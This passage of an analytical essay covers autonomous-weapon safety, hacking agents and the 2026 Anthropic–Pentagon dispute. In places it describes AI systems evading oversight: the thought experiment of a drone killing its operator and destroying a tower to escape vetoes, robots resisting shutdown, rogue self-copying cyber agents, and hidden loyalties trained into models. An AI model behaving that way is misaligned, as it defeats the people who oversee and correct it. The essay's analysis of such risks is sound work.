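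Many real arrangements fall in between. In the last row of the table, five separate command systems all install updates from one supplier, and the attacker has an additional 2% chance of corrupting those updates.

| Invented arrangement | Lose at least one fleet | Lose at least three | Lose all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent systems | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| One shared system | 10% | 10% | 10% |
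| Five systems, one update supplier | 42% | 2.8% | 2% |

The shared supplier barely changes the chance of losing one fleet, but it makes losing all five about 2,000 times as likely. An army could therefore buy five makes of drone, give each its own network, and still have most of its risk of losing them all come from one small supplier it never considered.

A single security flaw can affect many robots at once, as a case involving Shark robot vacuum cleaners showed. A researcher found that access taken from one vacuum let him send commands to another. In a single day he saw about 674,000 serial numbers on the same cloud network that responded in a way linked to the command feature, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. He took control only of a second vacuum that he had bought himself. The company fixed the fault on its own servers in July 2026. The shared network made this repair quick too,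 since owners didn't have to do anything.

A skilled enough attacker could compromise several fleets even if they share no hardware or suppliers. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, which suggests that success there depended much more on the model than on luck. If a 10% chance of compromise really means a 10% chance that some AI will be able to break into any network of this standard, then all five fleets are at risk together. Five separate networks would still give defenders more time to notice the attack and disconnect the remaining fleets.

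### Are hacking agents more dangerous than drones?

Some researchers think armies' software is more dangerous than their robots. Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that AI risk researchers and military ethicists have both overlooked autonomous programs that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state.

Dubber and Lazar argue that a drone that escapes control can do only limited damage because it needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. A hacking agent, by contrast, needs no resupply or repair and could copy itself. If it spread pieces of itself across computers in many countries, defenders would have to find every one, because the remaining pieces could rebuild the lost ones.

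They expect states to build such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these supplies puts pressure on an enemy. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack cut off the country's government. Both uses would encourage states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

As evidence that this is feasible, the paper goes through a standard list of seven stages in a cyberattack, from gathering information to doing the damage, and identifies AI tools that could already carry out each of the first six almost independently. The last stage, in which the agent decides for itself how to complete its mission, was the weakest in mid-2025, and nobody had publicly shown a complete agent in use. Zero Energy and the Hugging Face break-in have since made this gap look smaller.

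Dubber and Lazar's claim that an agent could survive for a long time on scattered computers has less support. They admit that running a large model in pieces over slow connections causes delays and makes hiding harder, but they call this an engineering problem that may take a few years to solve. An agent could keep full copies only on powerful idle machines and leave small programs elsewhere. But few idle machines could run the most capable models, and their owners might notice the use.

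Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They point out that computer networks follow strict rules, which makes them easier for a program to understand than a battlefield. Two simple self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017, though neither could adapt. This is good evidence that malicious software can spread widely, but weaker evidence that it could cause what Dubber and Lazar call a catastrophe. They put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of that scale, while most of the organisations hit by WannaCry and NotPetya recovered.

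The comparison with drones is also uneven, because it is between one rogue weapon and an agent with many copies. Ten thousand drones under one compromised command system would be much worse than an industrial accident, even if they could fly only once. But drones do most of their harm within range of where they are stored, while a cyberattack could cut off water in several countries on the same day.

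Armies may not be able to keep the two dangers separate. A state that built a hacking agent for war would want it to break into enemy command networks, including those that direct drones. If the agent escaped its owners' control, it would already have the skills to seize armed machines. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls that work when the computers can't be trusted. Both measures would also make drones harder to seize, but armies are introducing systems such as NGC2 largely to reduce the divisions between their networks.

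## Do the safeguards work?

An army can limit the harm from an armed drone even if the drone's software fails or someone hacks it. It can restrict where the drone may attack, make the drone check who sent an order, or require a person to approve each shot. Most of these safeguards work well against the problems they were designed for. They work less well if an enemy is jamming the radio, the crew has under a minute to react, or the orders themselves are harmful.

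### Limits on area, time and target

Before launch, an operator can load a boundary, a time limit and a list of permitted target types into the weapon. The weapon checks these against its position, its clock and the output of its classifier, and holds fire if any doesn't match. These checks don't need a radio link. The limits also reduce the harm from a bad classifier. A munition that searches one square kilometre passes about a tenth as many civilian trucks as one that searches ten, so it should make about a tenth as many mistakes.

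A programmed boundary works only if the weapon can measure its position accurately. Suppose jamming has blocked satellite navigation, and a drone's estimate of its position may be wrong by up to 1% of the distance it has flown. After 40 kilometres, the error may be 400 metres. To keep the drone inside a square two kilometres wide, the operator has to program a boundary 400 metres further in on each side. The resulting square is 1.2 kilometres wide and has 64% less area. A false navigation signal is worse than no signal, because the drone may calculate that it is inside the boundary when it is several kilometres outside.

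A weapon limited to certain types of target, such as tanks, can still attack anything its classifier mistakes for one. Limiting where it can attack doesn't protect a city from a commander who wants to attack it, or from an intruder who has taken over the command software, since either can draw the boundary around the city.

### Calling a weapon back

An abort command is a radio order to break off an attack. It covers cases nobody could foresee at launch, such as a ceasefire or a bus pulling up beside the target. But somebody has to notice the problem and send the order while the weapon can still turn away, and the weapon has to receive it.

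Engineers must therefore decide in advance what the machine does if it loses the link. Each choice has a cost.

| When the link fails, the machine | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | The army keeps it | An enemy can send every drone home by jamming |
| Lands or stops | It makes no more attacks | The enemy may capture it, or it may get in the way |
| Circles and waits | The link may come back | The battery runs down |
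| Attacks a target that a person already picked | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can call it off |
| Looks for a new target | It can do its whole job without a link | Software makes every later choice |

A fail-safe that stops a machine can create a new danger, as a trial off California showed in May 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats, running Anduril's software, rejected commands and went into idle as a fail-safe. The fail-safe worked as intended, but the drifting boats were then a hazard to other vessels.

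In combat, armies tend to let a weapon carry on by itself against a target a person has picked. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives two examples. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition could pursue a selected target after losing contact, and the quadcopters that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight path without a signal from the pilot. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone takes a minute to cover its last kilometre. In that time a cyclist could reach the target, and a pilot without contact could not stop the strike.

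### Orders that a machine can check

A drone can check that an order is genuine if the sender signs it digitally. The sender's computer combines the order with a secret key to produce a long number, and the drone checks that number with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single character of the order, the check fails. A time stamp or counter stops an enemy from recording a real attack order and replaying it the next day.

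Cryptographic signatures on commands are a strong defence against an outsider with a transmitter, but not against someone or something that has the key, such as an intruder, a plotting general or an AI. An army can make misuse harder by requiring two keys held by different people. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting each key and the chances are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.25%. If both keys are on the same network, the chance of getting both may be close to 5%.

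Permission to fire can also expire. If each robot needs a new signed permission every hour, people who discover a break-in can disarm the robots by withholding the next permission, without having to reach each one with an order to stop. However, an enemy who jams the link for an hour can disarm the force in the same way. That gives armies a reason to make permissions last longer, which would also give a hijacker more time to use the robots.

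### Telling friends from enemies

Air defence crews use a system called identification friend or foe. It sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a transponder on board sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, the codes may be out of date or the aircraft may be civilian.

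Suppose 2,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery and the equipment or codes fail on 0.5% of them, so ten do not reply. If two enemy aircraft also fly past in the same period, ten of the twelve silent aircraft are friendly.

On the ground, few soldiers and no civilians carry transponders, and a transponder's radio replies may reveal a soldier's position. Small drones are also difficult because they are so numerous and varied. Ukraine uses around 400 types, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and relies on its Delta battlefield software to coordinate them. Delta includes friend-or-foe identification, but soldiers need a working network to use it.

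### Fifty seconds to decide

Many people's preferred safeguard is a person who approves each attack. The time available for this varies enormously. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away leaves

15,000 metres ÷ 300 metres per second = 50 seconds

Confirming the radar track takes up part of that time. If the interceptor needs another 20 seconds to reach the missile, the crew has less than half a minute to decide.

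Suppose one operator faces 20 attacking drones and needs 10 seconds to judge each, or 200 seconds in total. If the drones were as fast as the missile, the operator could judge five before the other 15 arrived. Most drones are slower, so the operator would usually have time to judge more.

| Attacker | Distance at detection | Time until it arrives | Ten-second decisions one operator can make |
|---|---|---|---|
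| Missile, 300 metres a second | 15 km | 50 seconds | 5 |
| Missile, 300 metres a second | 5 km | 17 seconds | 1 |
| Drone, 50 metres a second | 15 km | 300 seconds | 30 |
| Drone, 50 metres a second | 3 km | 60 seconds | 6 |

Detecting targets early can therefore help keep humans in control as much as any rule can. Four operators could also barely handle the 20 fast targets in 50 seconds if they divided them perfectly. Or one operator could approve all 20 in a single decision, but would then be less likely to notice if one of them was an airliner.

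These figures support automatic defence much more than automatic attack. A truck parked behind the front poses no threat in the next 50 seconds, so its attacker can usually take another minute to look at it. NDTV reports that the April 2026 targeting doctrine says more broadly that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

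Attacking forces are usually short of people. CSIS counts three to six people behind each small drone that hits a target in Ukraine, including a commander who decides on the strike. Armies hope automation will let them use far fewer. In the busy district described above, the classifier flagged about 148 vehicles, of which 100 were civilian. One operator could check them all in about 25 minutes at 10 seconds each, but would need nearly five hours at two minutes each. An army that has cut its staff will be tempted to use the shorter check, even if 10 seconds is too short to recognise a delivery truck.

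### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of human supervision happened during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were broad and took little account of the missiles Iraq had. The aircraft did not respond to the friend-or-foe signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew did not have the wider picture of the airspace that a headquarters could have given them.

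The crew had about a minute to decide, and chose to fire. A person therefore approved the attack, but had little to go on except the computer's classification. The inquiry noted that the crew's training had stressed quick reactions and trust in the system, and had included little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

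In the second case, according to Scharre, the operators saw what looked like an incoming missile and brought their launchers to readiness. They did not realise that doing this in automatic mode would make the system fire.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that the Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles, but that its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions among some 60 Patriot batteries, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The task force recommended involving operators more and identifying aircraft better.

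That advice helps only if operators have information the computer lacks, and enough practice to disagree with it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the Patriot crews, has argued that people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over in seconds.

### Why jamming defeats a veto

A human on the loop can veto each attack, while a human in the loop has to approve it. Both need a radio link if the weapon is far away. Losing the link stops a weapon that needs approval from attacking, but a weapon that needs no approval can still attack, and the human can no longer veto it.

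Let q be the share of the time that the link works, and v the chance that an operator who can see a wrong target recognises the mistake. With a veto, a wrong attack goes ahead unless the link works and the operator catches the mistake, so the chance is 1 − qv. With approval, it goes ahead only if the link works and the operator misses the mistake, so the chance is q(1 − v). But requiring approval also blocks every correct attack that comes up while the link is down.

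Suppose operators catch 90% of the wrong targets they see and never reject a correct one.

| Design | Link works | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Correct attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 95% of the time | 14.5% | None |
| Veto | 20% of the time | 82% | None |
| Approval | 95% of the time | 9.5% | 5% |
| Approval | 20% of the time | 2% | 80% |

Under heavy jamming, an operator with a veto usually can't reach the drone to stop an attack. A drone that needs approval before attacking is safe under the same conditions, but nearly useless. An army that bought autonomous drones because of jamming won't want the approval requirement. With a veto, it can still tell the public that a person can stop every attack. That will be true on a test range, but jamming will make it mostly false at the front.

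Fibre-optic cables and satellite links reduce the risk that a drone loses contact with its operator, but do not eliminate it. If the link fails, terminal guidance can keep the drone on the target the operator chose, but the operator can no longer change that target.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes forbade an attack. After its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

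Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

The imaginary drone in the story was free to attack unless somebody stopped it, so destroying the tower that linked it to its operator removed the only obstacle. If it had needed approval for each attack, destroying the tower would not have helped it, though it might then have had a reason to deceive the operator. An AI that planned whole missions would be safer if it were designed to hold fire whenever it lost its link to the operator.

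Researchers testing robots driven by language models have misled some into unsafe actions and have seen a few resist shutdown.

### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Nobody can fully test a large neural network, but engineers can put a much simpler program between it and the trigger, an approach called run-time assurance. The network proposes an action, and the simple program checks it against a few fixed rules. If the action would break one, the program substitutes a safe action, such as climbing away. The automatic ground-collision system in the F-16 fighter works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the network. It takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving several pilots.

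A simple program can enforce rules about things a machine can measure, such as height, position, the number of shots in the last minute or the presence of a valid signature. It can't enforce a rule against shooting civilians, because it would need to recognise a civilian and would no longer be simple. Arkin's ethical governor has this difficulty. Its rules may be sound, but it applies them to whatever the classifier reports, even when the classifier is wrong.

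Such a program may be most useful for counting the drones it releases and pausing at a set number. In the earlier example of 1,000 drones with a shared fault, it could release 50, then hold the rest until a person had checked pictures of what the first batch hit. If all the drones had the fault that day, the army would make 50 wrong attacks instead of 1,000. But at half an hour per check, releasing all 20 batches would take more than nine hours, and the enemy would never face the whole force at once. The army could release the remainder after two or three good batches, but it would then miss a fault that appeared only at dusk.

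The simple program also has to be separate from the complex controller. If both run on the same chip, or if one update from the supplier can replace both, a hacker can remove the safeguard and corrupt the weapon in the same step.

The safeguards differ a great deal in which of the dangers in the previous sections they address.

| Safeguard | Faulty classifier | Outsider with a transmitter | Intruder or misaligned AI in the command software | Commander staging a coup |
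|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area and time limits | Reduce the harm | Help, unless navigation signals are false | Help only if they are locked | Help only if they are locked |
| Signed orders | No help | Strong | Weak | Weak without a second key holder |
| Friend-or-foe identification | Protects some friendly forces | Little help | Little help | No help |
| Approval of each attack | Helps if there is time | Helps if approvals are signed | Helps if approvals bypass that software | Helps if operators refuse |
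| Separate supervisory program | Limits the number of errors | Helps if it checks signatures | Helps if they can't alter it | Helps if he can't alter it |

The first two columns cover the failures that military engineers have dealt with for decades. In the last two, the effectiveness of the safeguards depends almost entirely on whether the person or program giving orders can also change the safeguards.

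### What testing can show

Testing a weapon before it is fielded should reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix, but showing that it is very safe takes a huge number of trials. A drone that fails on 1% of its flights has about a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a military would need about 30,000 flights without a failure.

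Even then, the result would apply only to the software version tested and to conditions like those in the test. Armies at war change their software every few weeks, and their enemies look for situations the testers left out.

Recent American trials have produced more basic failures. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and a second had hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier incident, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed these setbacks to software failures and human error. *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI, Operational Challenges Highlight Risks*, an Epoch Times article (Spredemann, 2026), also describes mixed results, with systems that stalled and software that behaved unpredictably outside controlled settings.

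Trials are meant to find such faults, and none of these reports describes a weapon attacking the wrong target. But they show that some of the machines could not yet steer and stop reliably, and those abilities are easier to test than the choice of a target.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules for these safeguards are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Developers must test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. Both kinds of weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

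Designers must also protect the weapon against tampering and hacking, in proportion to the harm an intruder could do. Trained operators need a display they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing and a clear way to switch its functions on and off. After the first operational tests, any change to the software requires further testing to confirm that it has not damaged critical safety features. Before fielding, developers must show that they can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. These last two requirements conflict, because reprogramming a weapon quickly leaves less time to retest it.

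The directive's goal is to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", rather than eliminate it, while still achieving the mission. It gives no number for what is acceptable.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Whether a weapon needs these reviews depends on how the department intends to use it.

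| Weapon and intended use | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only the truck its operator picked | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically while the crew supervises | No |
| Similar gun protecting an uncrewed boat from drones, with a supervisor | No |
| The same gun, used automatically against people | Yes |
| Munition that searches an area for any tank of one type | Yes |
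| Jammer that chooses enemy radars by itself and destroys nothing | No |
| Program that carries out cyberattacks | Outside the directive |

The exemptions for defensive weapons are reasonable because a crew has little time to respond to a missile. They cover only attacks on objects, and an operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. Excluding cyber weapons is harder to defend if Dubber and Lazar are right about hacking agents, though other rules may apply to cyber weapons.

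The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the general duties to test the weapon and check its legality remain. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision of the 2026 defence act on notifying Congress of such waivers. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore can't tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

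### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often think it does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in department policy.

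Judgement exercised before launch may be enough to satisfy the rule, so even a loitering munition that nobody can recall could comply. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. Flexibility is sensible in a rule that covers both a ship's gun and an attack drone, but it leaves the decision to the three officials who review the weapon and gives outsiders no way to show that those officials got it wrong.

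Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive shows the department is serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Campaigners want "meaningful human control" instead, a phrase that has also proved hard to define in treaty talks.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also loose. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be up to 10 kilometres away by then, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks or things that look like tanks.

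The 2012 version said more clearly that an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that lost its communications link must not select any target a person had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits that sentence, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies much the same.

Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their owners use them that way. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security. Such a restriction protects people only while the owners keep it, and removing it may take a new setting and a new order but no change to the drone itself. American commanders would need approval before using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, but a foreign buyer would follow its own rules.

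The directive is also poorly suited to command software. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that programs that assign targets to many drones should count as autonomous weapons if they can select and attack targets without human involvement. Its proposal would apply the reviews to any military AI agent whose actions could lead to a death. That would include the general-purpose models that matter most to the takeover argument, which officials might otherwise treat as office software.

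### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to complete it and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Unless the Pentagon has since changed the policy without announcing it, the 2023 text still applies.

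The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable systems, orders standard test methods and proposes an AI test range, but it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It bars companies from having the ability to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval. This would rule out a kill switch controlled by the manufacturer, but not one controlled by the army.

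Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident in a hastily fielded system, because allies might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress has begun writing limits into law.

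The Pentagon has already sped up the approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September that sets a 10-day target for legal reviews and forbids the services from repeating a safety review unless a change creates a new risk. Officials must give interim approval if tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. Soldiers under attack from drones have good reason to want faster approval. But guns that defend a base automatically are often exempt from the senior reviews, so the ordinary reviews are the main check on them.

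### How closely Pentagon projects follow the rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of 10 Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using their system in operations. Officials on four projects said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

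The six projects whose teams had found risks are the least worrying, because those teams can do something about them. The survey covered one official from each of 10 projects, out of more than 300. Some of the projects were analysis tools rather than weapons, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all the projects.

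The tenets come from a 2021 memo, so they are weaker than the directive. The uncertainty about monitoring still matters, because a classifier that passed its tests in spring may do badly in snow or after the enemy repaints its trucks, and someone has to monitor it to find out. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the directive requires a monitoring system before fielding.

In 2023, the Pentagon office that teaches staff about responsible AI was allowed 10 employees. In February 2026 it had three, and GAO expected the other posts to stay empty. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the understaffing and clarify who oversees the work, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

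## Who may set limits inside the United States

The Pentagon writes most of the American rules for autonomous weapons and can rewrite them. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep two of its own limits on military use of its model, Claude, and the government excluded the company from defence work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, and Congress has drafted limits that a defence secretary could not remove alone.

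### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon's use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security risk when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

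That autumn it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

The company gave a different reason for each ban. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence, but wrote that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not taken up his offer. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine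 these into a picture of anyone's life.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but wanted to be free to use AI for all lawful purposes. Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, nobody at the Pentagon was asking Anthropic for autonomous weapons run by language models. The two sides were therefore arguing about who would decide whether the Pentagon could have such weapons if it ever wanted them.

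On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

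Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

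### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it was still discussing joint work on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

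On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, which covers any person who might "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulation, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

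| | California court, August | Washington appeals court, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it stands beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could apply to any developer that can send out software updates.

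The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the two laws are worded differently. But the courts also disagreed about the facts, since only one found retaliation for speech. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had announced no decision by then (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

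### Should a supplier have a say in war?

The government's supporters appeal first to democracy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it means no harm. Voters can't remove Amodei, and another company's chief executive might set limits that voters like much less.

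According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. A crew with 50 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its two limits, and nobody has shown that a missile crew depended on Claude. But commanders could reasonably object to such a rule even before they needed an exception.

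The fear of sabotage deserves more weight than Michael gave it in his memo. A company that wanted to give its model a secret loyalty could do so during training and would not need access afterwards. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but it might not detect a well-hidden loyalty. At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

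But any supplier could hide a loyalty in this way. Excluding the one that argued in public doesn't stop the others from hiding one, and may teach them to keep quiet about their models' faults. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The appeals judges were sceptical about the harm to its reputation because its reported value had risen above $900 billion.

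Anthropic bases its case for the weapons ban on its knowledge of its own models. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Horowitz, who agrees that today's models are unreliable, doubted that a weapon run by one would pass the Pentagon's own reviews. If he is right, the ban would have been a small burden on the Pentagon, but it would also have prevented little. A ban justified by poor reliability also loses its justification as the models improve, even though a reliable robot army would be more useful to someone planning a coup.

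Gaps in the law give the company's supporters a better argument. A promise to use AI lawfully offers little protection where no law applies, and neither Congress nor the Pentagon's directive requires a person to approve each attack. Horowitz replied that other rules on the use of force, tied to the law of armed conflict, keep commanders responsible whatever the directive says. He thought anyone who expected the Pentagon to break the law had a reason not to sell to it at all. That answers the fear of lawbreaking, but Amodei complained that the surveillance he objected to is already legal.

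### What other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using the company's technology to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes decisions automatically. The contract itself allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids the Pentagon to let the AI direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

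That wording is much narrower than a ban, because human judgement before launch may be enough to satisfy the directive. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later. This matters because Trump ordered a new directive in June. The published text dates the 2023 directive in the sentence about testing but gives no date in the sentence about human control, so lawyers could argue over which policy governs human control.

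OpenAI relies more on technology. It offers its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software, including programs that flag forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. Horowitz thought the cloud requirement was a real limit for weapons that work without a data link, but command-and-control software often has one. A cloud model could assign targets to hundreds of drones that carry only simple guidance. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on its monitoring and contract.

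| Limit | Kind | What the company can do after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on two uses | Contractual | It can't see whether the Pentagon complies |
| Refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude | Technical | It can supply a new model but can't change the old one |
| OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons | Contractual | It can end the contract after a breach |
| OpenAI's cloud-only delivery | Technical | It keeps its models off drones and other local devices |
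| OpenAI's safety software | Technical | It can watch for forbidden uses and update the software |

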